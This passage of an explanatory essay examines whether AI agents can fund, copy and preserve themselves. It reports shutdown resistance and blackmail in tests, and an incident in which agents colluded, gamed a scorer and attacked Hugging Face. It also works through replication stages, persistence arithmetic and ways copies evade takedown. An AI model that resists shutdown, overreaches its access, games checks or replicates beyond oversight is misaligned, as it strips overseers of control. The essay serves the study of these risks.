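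The company that provides the model has similar power. In April 2026 sami, an agent that ran on Claude, wrote in a post that it would be "done" if Anthropic decided that autonomous agents on OpenClaw broke its rules. OpenClaw would let the agent switch to another company's model, but a weaker model might not be able to do the same work.

sami had already lost an account to a platform. In *Week 1* (2026), sami openlife describes how GitHub banned it on its seventh day, probably because its activity looked automated. People then set up another code server for it and gave it a rented machine. Qu and colleagues' solution is for an agent to keep copies on several hosts, but that takes abilities beyond earning money.

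### Six agents with a budget

sami was the first of six agents in an experiment in artificial life, a field whose researchers try to produce lifelike behaviour in software, machines or chemicals. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, wanted to know whether such agents could keep themselves going on the open internet. They gave the agents no assigned tasks and followed them for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026. Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on GPT-5.4, while the sixth used a version of Google's open-weight model Gemma on a local machine.

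The agents ran on OpenClaw, with its heartbeat and the text files that define an agent's character, but the researchers rebuilt much of the rest:

- **Memory.** Software breaks an agent's experiences into short statements, and a model judges which statements are related and how strongly. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's memory had 2,690 entries and 10,210 links. Following the links requires no model call, which saves money. In a test with twelve questions, this method put an average of 721 tokens into the model per question, compared with 20,226 when the model received an index of the whole memory.
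- **Identity files.** Each agent writes its own description of itself and a policy for how to act, and background processes propose changes based on recent experience.
- **An adjustable heartbeat.** At first the researchers set the interval. They later let the agents change it.
- **A budget.** Every model call reduces the agent's balance, and the rules treat an empty balance as death. Masumori and colleagues call this a metabolism.

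Other processes read messages, checked wallets, suggested possible actions and built missing skills. A seventh agent, kei, changed the code under human supervision and didn't have to sustain itself.

Masumori and colleagues intended the budget to make wasted tokens matter to an agent, much as wasted energy leaves a bacterium worse off by its own norms. The heartbeat timer shows how this could work. The agent sami initially woke every five minutes, found nothing to do and went back to sleep, which used up most of its daily budget until the researchers lengthened the interval. An agent that sets its own interval can save money by sleeping longer, which makes its timer more like the bacterium's tumbling.

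### How the $600 ran out

No agent earned enough to keep running before the starting balance of $600 ran out. After its first week, sami had $499 left, so it had spent about $14 a day. At that rate, $600 would last until about 7 May. On 9 May, Masumori and colleagues introduced a basic income of $15 a day.

Much of the early spending paid only for starting sessions. By sami's count, each start cost $0.73, so starting its 14 sessions on day four cost $10.22.

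*What Happens When an AI Agent Tries to Get a Job* (2026), by sami openlife, describes sami's search for jobs and lists four places to find them: rewards for fixing open-source software, a market where agents bid for jobs, a site offering small marketing tasks, and writing. Each reward attracted more than 30 competing entries, and sami's bids on the job market were all rejected. Two writing platforms shut sami's accounts.

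Masumori and colleagues say the agents didn't earn enough because the software wasn't yet good enough at sustained, self-directed work and because the internet offers agents almost no way to earn. Many websites require a phone number or a test meant to prove the user is human.

The basic income also shows how the budget differs from a metabolism. The researchers decided that an empty balance meant death and could waive that rule, but food can't revive a bacterium that has starved to death. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes the same difference in agents that pay their own running costs through a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. Such an agent freezes when its wallet is empty, and anyone can revive it by adding money, even decades later.

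### What one sale paid for

Around day 79, sami collected 20 of its essays into a short book, and around day 85 a stranger bought it for $5. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned.

How much running time the $5 sale bought depends on whether each agent received $15 a day or all six shared it. sami's blog suggests that each agent had its own allowance. In *What $15 a Day Buys You*, samiopenlife says it has a daily limit of $15 in model credits and stops when it reaches the limit, until seven in the morning, Tokyo time. It spent $14 a day in its first week, which also fits a $15 allowance for one agent. At that rate, the sale paid for a third of a day, or eight hours.

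Another post, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, gives sami's budget as $30 a day, in which case the sale paid for only four hours. This figure is less credible. The $2,370 total is 79 times $30, but sami had only $600 for its first six weeks. Adding $15 a day from 9 May brings the total to about $1,155 by 14 June, the date its blog gives for the sale. A language model writes sami's posts, and they sometimes contradict each other, so they are weaker evidence than the researchers' own account.

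The posts also mention that a client had earlier paid sami $50 for a bot it built in its second week. Masumori and colleagues don't count this as independent income, perhaps because someone had arranged the job. Even with the $50, sami had earned less than 5% of what it had received.

samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* reports eleven book sales by 12 August, for a total of $55. If the allowance was still $15 a day, sami's model calls over the 60 days to that date could have cost $900, and the sales would have covered about 6% of that cost. To break even on model calls alone, sami would have needed to sell three books a day, but it averaged one every five or six days.

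Some of this money may have been meant more to support sami than to pay for a book. *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (samiopenlife, 2026) reports that one reader made three of the first six purchases. That reader had read 88 of sami's free essays before buying the first volume (samiopenlife, *What Buying Looked Like*). sami's posts had also asked readers to buy its work to help keep sami running.

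sami couldn't have sold the fourth volume alone either. It wrote the text, but Masumori set up the files, the payment system and the shop page. The agent produced something that a few people were willing to pay for, while a person supplied the means of selling it.

### Human help and a new prompt

Throughout the experiment, the researchers created accounts, repaired failures and added software, often at an agent's request. They defend this as part of their method, since they wanted to study a system that could change and to find out what it needed. But people also supplied sami's server, so the $15 a day didn't cover everything in Qu and colleagues' break-even condition.

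OpenClaw's default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant without independent goals and instructed it not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this text and told the agents that they were artificial life in the real world. They also relabelled the speakers in the transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".

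After these changes, the agents sent far more "spontaneous" messages, which the researchers defined as those sent when nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. These messages could still follow a wake-up by the timer. Masumori and colleagues accept that they can't cleanly separate the agents' own development from the effect of the new prompt. It is also uncertain when sami's prompt changed, because sami dates the change to its fifth day, almost a month before late April.

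The agents could also learn that the project was framed as an experiment in artificial life. Their prompts didn't mention this, but the researchers didn't hide it, and several agents discussed the research. sami submitted a paper about itself to an artificial-life conference, which rejected it. One of the reviewers' objections was that somebody else funded sami's energy budget. samiopenlife accepts this objection in *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*.

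All this weakens the evidence that the agents became more active of their own accord, because the researchers had changed the prompt in a way that encouraged it. But it makes the agents' failure to cover their costs more convincing, because they had working accounts, people to repair them and permission to seek money. The experiment can't separate a lack of ability from a lack of opportunity, since the agents faced both at once. A stronger model might have found more work, though it might also have cost more per call.

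Masumori and colleagues write that they "claim neither closure nor autopoiesis". Their agents don't sustain themselves, and the budget still comes from outside. They add that a model can be good at solving problems it is given but much worse at finding problems whose solutions would keep it running. They suggest a separate layer of software that sets goals and turns them into concrete tasks for the model.

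The identity files form a small loop like the one formed by the checklist and the plan discussed earlier. An agent that earned its budget would also secure the money for its model calls itself, but it would still be buying inference from others.

### Spore.fun

An earlier project had agents that held far more money. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, a network that rents out computers, launched Spore.fun in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed it through the agents' posts, payment records and interviews with two developers. They describe the following life cycle:

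1. A new agent issues its own memecoin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly as a joke or in the hope that its price will rise.
2. It promotes the token on X and pays for its computing from the proceeds.
3. If the token's total market value reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring with slightly altered settings.
4. If the token doesn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent deletes itself and any money left goes to a common fund.

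The wallets' keys are kept in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. An operator therefore can't simply take an agent's money or secretly alter its program, but the machine's owner can still switch it off. The agents run on servers provided through Phala, so they depend on a host even when their wallets are full.

The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025 it was the only one still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. At sami's running cost of $15 a day, that sum would last almost 21 years, provided the agent could spend it at its stated value. The agent's token had a total market value of $1.1 million, but that figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, not cash. Selling a large share of the tokens would push the price down.

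People who buy a memecoin usually hope to resell it at a higher price, so this money wasn't necessarily payment for entertainment, although the agent did publish 17,214 posts and replies between January and April 2025. Market conditions also had a large effect. A developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that money poured into the first two offspring's tokens almost immediately. Traders and automated programs known as snipers bought new tokens the moment they appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers and made it harder for a new agent to raise money. The descendants used variants of the same software and none of them lasted, so the money in the original agent's wallet is weak evidence that the method works in general.

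### Gifts, token prices and trading profits

Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey, asked for funds on X and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Hu and Rong call this an investment, but it was closer to a gift, since Andreessen wasn't paying for a piece of work. GOAT, a memecoin associated with the chatbot, later reached a market value of $1 billion, but that wasn't the chatbot's income.

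Gifts and memecoin income can both keep an agent running, and both count the same as wages toward breaking even. A single gift of $50,000 would pay for about nine years at $15 a day. But a gift depends on one person's decision, and memecoin income depends on buyers staying interested. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this sort rely on memecoins alone, so a platform could cut off their income by changing its rules.

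Trading profits depend on starting capital as well as skill. An agent that costs $15 a day to run must earn $5,475 a year. With $100,000 to invest, it would need an annual return of about 5.5% after fees, which an ordinary investment might provide without any skill on the agent's part. With $600, it would need more than 900%. A trading agent may therefore cover its running costs mainly because someone gave it enough money at the start.

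### Agents that do paid work or run shops

Income from work is better evidence that an agent can replace a sponsor, because customers have a reason to keep paying as long as the work is useful. The Remote Labor Index tested agents on freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% for Manus, one of the best agents in the original test. That result dates from 2025, so current agents may do much better.

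An agent with a low success rate can still make a profit. If a job pays $100 and an agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, it earns an average of $2.50 per attempt. Qu and colleagues mention MiniMax M2.5, a model that its maker says costs about one dollar an hour to run in some configurations. An agent using it could spend up to two and a half hours on each attempt without losing money. But it would fail 39 clients out of 40, and a freelance platform would probably close its account.

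Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran with help from the safety company Andon Labs. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment, and the model had to keep it stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic later reported that the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

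In a second phase, Anthropic used a newer model and added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable, with about 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways. Anthropic had changed several things at once, so the new chief executive may not have caused the improvement. The profit also doesn't show that the agent paid for itself, because the shop's income would also have to cover the model calls, and Andon Labs still handled the deliveries.

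Some developers describe their agents as self-funding. AI Tinkerers' *Anicca* (2026), a notice for an event in Tokyo, presents a Claude-based agent that sells apps, e-books and music and gives a tenth of its revenue to ten people. Its reported monthly revenue is $67.99, which leaves about $61 after the donations. The agent has more than 60 scheduled jobs. If 60 of them each ran once a day at $0.0275, the price of a short OpenClaw wake-up in the earlier example, they would cost $49.50 a month, leaving less than $12 for making and selling the products.

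The blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues mention is more likely to have broken even. According to its builder, it published over 2,000 posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents per post. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, a 1,500-token post would cost just under four cents to write. That would leave about six cents for input tokens, hosting and failed attempts, and a cheaper model would leave more. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow field, or only some of the time, and blogging could be such a field. But the figures come from the builder alone, and one week is too short to tell whether a platform would keep paying for thousands of automated posts.

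## Can an agent move to another host?

An agent that pays for its own model calls still stops if its cloud provider switches off the only server it runs on. To survive that, it needs a working copy somewhere else, and a copy needs more than the agent's files. It can either keep calling the same hosted model or run the weights itself:

| What the copy needs | Calling the same hosted model | Running the weights itself |
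|---|---|---|
| Model | A key that the provider accepts | The weights, from the old machine or a public download |
| Harness | OpenClaw or a similar program | The same, plus inference software |
| Persona and memory files | Often less than a megabyte | The same |
| Credentials | Keys for email and other services | The same |
| Machine | A small server | Enough memory for the weights and the key-value cache |
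| Payment | The server and every model call | The hardware and electricity, or the rent for them |

The forum essay *Personality self-replicators* describes an example of the easier kind of move. Alice tells her OpenClaw agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a cloud company. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its persona files across and starts the new agent. If the copy also uses Alice's key for its model calls, she can stop both agents by cancelling that key. The copy runs on a new server but still depends on Alice and the same model provider.

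Moving the weights removes the need for that provider but takes much longer. Over a connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, a megabyte of persona files and history takes less than a second. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each is a terabyte and would take more than nine days. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says that sending even 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new machine would be easy to notice. An agent built on an open-weight model can avoid the upload by having the new machine download the weights from a public site, but an agent built on a closed model can usually move only its files.

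*Persona self-replication experiment* describes a case between moving files and moving weights. Researchers gave a character from GPT-4o access to services that retrain models and a more capable helper, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The character directed the training of an ordinary copy of GPT-4o to behave like it. It did the same with Llama 70B, an open-weight model, but the result was less faithful. The character's own list of what to preserve worked better than the researchers' list. The new weights carried some of the character, but the experiment depended on tools and accounts that people had provided.

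### Four stages in RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, tests the parts of such a move separately. RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues published in April 2025, has 86 tasks in four areas:

- **Obtaining resources**, such as money and computing power.
- **Obtaining a model**, by getting the weights out of the place where they are stored. RepliBench also considers agents that keep calling a hosted model and can skip this stage.
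- **Setting up a copy** on the new machine.
- **Keeping the copy running** for a long time.

The 2025 models did best at obtaining computing power, for instance by getting around a cloud company's controls. They had trouble setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. One difficult task required an agent to start a copy that could start another. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian account of the tests, adds that the models also struggled with providers' identity checks on customers. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they were improving quickly.

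By December 2025, success rates on UK AISI's replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computers.

A 60% success rate on separate tasks may be higher than an agent's chance of completing a move, which requires success at all four stages. If the agent had a 60% chance at each stage, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four in 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of attempts. An agent that can retry would do better, unless its failures alert the provider. UK AISI warns that passing every component task wouldn't guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish.

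### Tests of the whole sequence

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China gave two open-weight models a harness and told them to copy themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine. A forum review, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, calls the task rather trivial because it mostly consisted of copying a running system to another filesystem in about 30 steps. The researchers also supplied the hardware, so the models didn't have to obtain a machine.

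In May 2026, Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that agents could install working copies on other computers in a test network. But the researchers had instructed the agents to do this and had deliberately made the targets vulnerable. The closed models also installed an open model instead of themselves.

In an Anthropic study from October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models of up to 30 billion weights, some of which could run on much cheaper hardware than a data centre's. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. The small models could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them.

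A much larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the sequence in a simplified test with eight simulated Android devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that it reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and didn't fit on the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about a hundredth as many weights, instead of itself. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

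Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, and a model could match GLM-5.2's score without being as good at setting up copies of itself. Anthropic said no fully autonomous replicator exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

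### How much computing does an agent need to continue?

In another part of the study, Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion weights, Gemma4-26B-A4B, on 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 13 gigabytes, while each box had at most 4 gigabytes of memory, so Anthropic had to split it across them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second.

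At 0.39 tokens per second, an agent would take about 21 minutes to write a 500-token step. Writing 50 such steps would take almost 18 hours, and the boxes would also have to process the prompts and tool results.

This is far too slow for a person waiting for a bug fix, but an agent can keep running on very little computing power if nobody is waiting. A 100-token reply to an hourly heartbeat would take just over four minutes. If the boxes drew five watts each, they would use 54 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, which would cost $10.80 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The agent would struggle to earn even that if it competed for work with agents that finish the same job in minutes.

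Making another copy of an agent can take days. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimates that setting up inference at the speed of the television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the Gemma model. Anthropic also estimated that two million such boxes, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with a combined output equal to about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre accelerator. The boxes in the experiment shared a local network, so groups scattered across different homes would probably be slower.

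Splitting a model across machines also makes each copy more fragile, because the copy stops whenever one machine fails, unless a spare can take over. If each of 15 machines works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 work at once only 86% of the time. Fifteen complete copies on 15 larger machines would be more robust, because any one of them could keep running if the others failed.

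### When copies start faster than they stop

A group of copies can last even if no single copy does, provided that copies start faster than they stop. Qu and colleagues' third level of self-sovereignty implies this persistence condition. In its simplest form it is

dN/dt = (b − d)N

N is the number of running copies, b is the number of new copies each one starts per day, and d is the share of copies that stop each day because of takedowns, faults or unpaid bills. The group grows if b is greater than d, which means that each copy starts more than one other, on average, before it stops. N then doubles every ln 2 / (b − d) days. If b is less than d, the group shrinks.

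If Qwen3.5-9B needs 40 hours for each attempt to set up inference, it can make 0.6 attempts a day. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the model succeeded in 45% of its attempts at first, and in 61% to 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next. At 45%, each copy would start 0.27 others a day and would have to last an average of 3.7 days for the group to persist. At 84%, the highest rate with notes, it would start 0.5 a day and would have to last an average of only two days. This calculation is optimistic because it leaves out the time needed to find another machine and copy files to it.

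Meeting the condition on average doesn't guarantee survival. If copies start and stop at random and b is twice d, a group that begins with a single copy has a 50% chance of dying out, because the first few copies may all stop early. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a small replicator might double in days. Their projection is for a system nobody has demonstrated, and it also depends on how quickly people respond.

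The formula works best when copies stop one at a time, but some measures stop many at once. *Personality self-replicators* considers four ways to intervene. Hosting companies can close servers, model providers can refuse requests, financial services can cut off money, and security researchers can find a flaw that disables the harness. Copies that all call the same hosted model can start within minutes, but if the provider recognised their requests, it could stop them all together unless they could switch to another model.

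Copies with their own weights start much more slowly than copies that call a hosted model, but to stop them, someone has to find the machines, or the people who run them, and shut down each copy separately. Either kind may be hard to find. An agent that only calls a hosted model looks much like any other web application, while the transfer of several gigabytes of weights is easier to spot.

### Independent of every host, or only of any particular one?

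The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 never left OpenAI's machines. *On the Loose* calls them rogue but not sovereign, since someone could have found the machines that held their weights and shut them down. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, likewise treats breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test environment as having happened, but full escape as hypothetical.

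Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, argues in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that an agent on someone else's hardware might have nobody to turn it off, because either the agent would be paying for the service itself or the people paying wouldn't know it was there. If there were copies on enough such hosts, no single owner could shut them all down. Today's agents lack this kind of independence.

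A comparison with bacteria also supports calling this independence. A bacterium needs sugar but doesn't need any particular drop of it, and we still say it maintains itself when it swims from one source to the next. An agent that noticed its server was about to become too expensive and moved to another in time would show adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense. Relocation counts towards self-maintenance only when the agent brings it about, not when an operator moves its files.

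The comparison is less convincing after the move. A bacterium uses the new sugar to rebuild itself, while an agent on a new server answers email or starts another copy. Someone still pays the bill for Aguirre's hidden agent. An agent with many servers available still depends on a host, just as a flu virus with millions of cells available still needs one to reproduce.

Many hosts may also depend on the same supplier. Gulf News reports that a faulty update from one cybersecurity company in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and financial firms around the world. Copies of an agent on thousands of television boxes could likewise fail together if the manufacturer changed the boxes' software.

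An agent might copy itself most easily inside the company that developed it. According to Albeu, an Albanian news site, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more feasible where the infrastructure for powerful models already exists. The company would already have suitable machines and inference software, but all the copies would depend on that one company.

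An agent that can change hosts is harder to control, though it is still not self-sufficient. A copy on another continent could keep running for months after the first server shut down, but every copy would stop if people no longer maintained the machines.

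## Do agents act to keep themselves running?

Tests of self-replication mostly measured ability, because the researchers told the agents to copy themselves. Whether an agent would try without being told is a matter of tendency. The chance that it does something unprompted depends on both:

P(act) = P(try) × P(succeed | try)

If an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts to keep itself running but never tries unless told to, its chance of doing so unprompted is zero. However, it is hard to show that an agent never tries. If it makes no attempt in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean about 3,000 attempts in a million runs.

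### Three explanations

Suppose an agent disables a program that was about to switch it off. There are three possible explanations:

- Usefulness: the agent has a task and can't finish it once it is off.
- Imitation: the model learned from human writing, in which people and fictional machines usually fight for their lives, and it continues the scene in the same way.
- A norm of its own: continuing to run is good for the agent itself, as sugar is good for a bacterium, whatever task it has.

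*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the best-known argument that AI systems will resist shutdown. For many goals in many situations, an agent is more likely to reach its goal if it continues to exist. Agents with very different goals would therefore be likely to preserve themselves, and so to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals at once, and that one of them, such as respecting people's wishes, may outweigh the others.

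A simple calculation makes room for both the argument and the objection. Let V be the value of finishing the task by the agent's own standards, p₁ the chance of finishing if it resists shutdown, p₀ the chance if it complies, and c the cost it assigns to disobeying. It resists if

(p₁ − p₀)V > c

With V = 10, p₁ = 0.9, p₀ = 0 and c = 4, the agent gains V(p₁ − p₀) = 9 by resisting and loses 4, so it resists. If its instructions rank shutdown above the task, c might rise to 20, and the agent complies. Once the task is finished, p₁ and p₀ are equal, so the agent has no reason to resist.

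An agent that reasons this way may switch itself off. Thorstad presents a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, the agent presses the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown to what it expects to happen while it stays on. If it has the opposite preference, it prevents anyone from pressing the button.

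The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Situation | If continuing is useful for the task | If the model imitates text | If the agent has a norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | No resistance | Resistance if the scene reads like a threat | Resistance |
| Shutdown would help with the task | The agent shuts itself down | Depends on the story | Resistance, or at least reluctance |
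| A real threat appears only in technical data, such as a nearly full disk | A response if the task is at risk | Little response | A response |
| Researchers reword the prompt but leave the threat unchanged | A change only if the wording affects the task or its priority | Often a large change | Little change |

An agent's behaviour alone can't fully establish that it has a norm of its own. A developer could train a model to resist shutdown in every situation, and the model would then act as if continuing to run mattered to it. Barandiaran and colleagues' normativity condition also requires the norm to arise from the system's own organisation.

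### Energy and poison in a simulated world

Before OpenLife, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents that compete for food. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy per step if it moved and 1 if it stayed put, and died when it ran out. An energy source supplied 50 units. Agents could also share energy, kill a neighbour to take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

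When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being asked to. Most reproduced when they had close to 150 units of energy, which must have left them with almost none. An agent with a strong drive to stay alive would more likely have saved some energy first.

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 energy units each and no energy sources. Each could last 20 steps by staying still, or at most twice that by killing the other. In some trials, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told agents to fetch a treasure and warned them that the way led through poison that would soon kill them.

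| Model | Attacked, normal prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini always obeyed.

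Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts. They take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that it had treated the original scenario as a matter of survival. But the extra sentence changed neither the energy rule nor the danger, so an agent with a norm based on its energy would have had the same reason to attack. The drop fits imitation better, since a starving character and a game player behave differently in stories.

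The experiment also probably had only six trials per condition, since all the percentages in the table are multiples of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials with one prompt and in one with the other. A difference at least that large would occur in about 8% of such experiments even if the sentence had no effect.

The results for individual models don't fit a single survival instinct either. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly refused to enter the poison, yet in 83% of the two-agent trials it gave away energy it needed to stay alive.

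An agent that refuses to enter the poison may be trying to survive or only to get the treasure, since it can't bring the treasure back if it dies. Agents on the safe path advanced about 14 squares, while those that obeyed despite the poison got about half as far, presumably because they died on the way.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that evolution has shaped how people write about decisions and that models learn these patterns from the text, which is close to imitation. Their prompt also encouraged such patterns, with statements that agents could "die" and "kill" and a count of the steps each had "survived". Replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording gave similar results, but the agents could still die in that version.

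### Blackmail and shutdown scripts

In other tests in 2025, the threat was to the model itself instead of a character in a simulation. Thorstad recounts one by Anthropic in which Claude 4 could infer from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The usefulness of staying running doesn't explain all the results of these tests. In one version, Anthropic gave the models no particular goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities, but most still used blackmail. The models were plausibly imitating fiction, because an inbox that contains both a secret and a deadline resembles the start of a thriller. Some may also have suspected that they were being tested.

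Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems, which they fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a warning that running the command again would start a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

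The script would have shut down only the machine on which the model ran its commands. It would not have affected the weights of these closed models, which were on their developers' servers. A model that blocked the script kept its tools and its chance to finish the task.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the user's message told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade specified that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when it wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

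Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explained the behaviour. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers gave shutdown priority and told three models how to comply, by continuing to run the command, none resisted, even when told that a newer model would replace the one being shut down. The models also complied in every run when the request came after they had finished the task, as expected under the usefulness explanation.

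In a small replication published in December 2025 by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, OpenAI's o4-mini blocked the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it, compared with 23% in Palisade's larger test. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, it never did so in another 100 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The replication also doesn't show how the much stronger models of 2026 behave, since o4-mini dates from April 2025.

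Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, which is the claim he is criticising. But they don't cast much doubt on the finding that capable models sometimes block a shutdown to finish a task.

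An agent could therefore be hard to switch off even if it has no lasting drive to survive. If it concludes in each session that staying on helps with the current task, it may resist in many settings, and the operator would have to anticipate each one in the instructions. This makes the usefulness of staying on a serious safety problem, but one that arises from the tasks people assign.

### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

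OpenAI's agents broke into real systems in July 2026, which provides evidence from outside a staged scenario. The main source on their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts with help from AI agents.

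OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon found a way to get the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers. Around 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked.

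The belief was false because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack. The agents were aiming for a score, and each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so an agent trying to keep itself running would have had a reason not to submit.

Some agents put their own runs at risk for the group. Recruiter agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Several recruits crashed or ended their runs this way. In the earlier formula, p₁ and p₀ are both close to zero for an agent that already expects to fail, so it has almost nothing to gain by continuing. A norm of its own would still have given it a reason to keep running.

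An agent's pursuit of its own task doesn't explain why it would help unfamiliar agents with theirs. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggest that models may have learned this from human data, or may have a broader aversion to harming other agents. Either explanation fits the Hugging Face agents' behaviour better than a norm of self-preservation does.

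Treating the group as the relevant individual does not show that the agents acted to keep themselves running. One could argue for treating it that way because many of the agents probably shared weights, since one model was responsible for most of the activity. The agents also maintained shared tools and monitored the resets that occasionally set their containers back to an earlier state, but the group needed those things to cheat on a test. By contrast, a honeybee often dies when it stings an intruder, but the sting helps keep the colony alive.

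METR could examine only part of the incident, mainly the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded how training had produced the behaviour, and could remove confidential information. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI also called this model "highly persistent", apparently referring to how long it kept working on a task.

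### Crossing someone else's boundary

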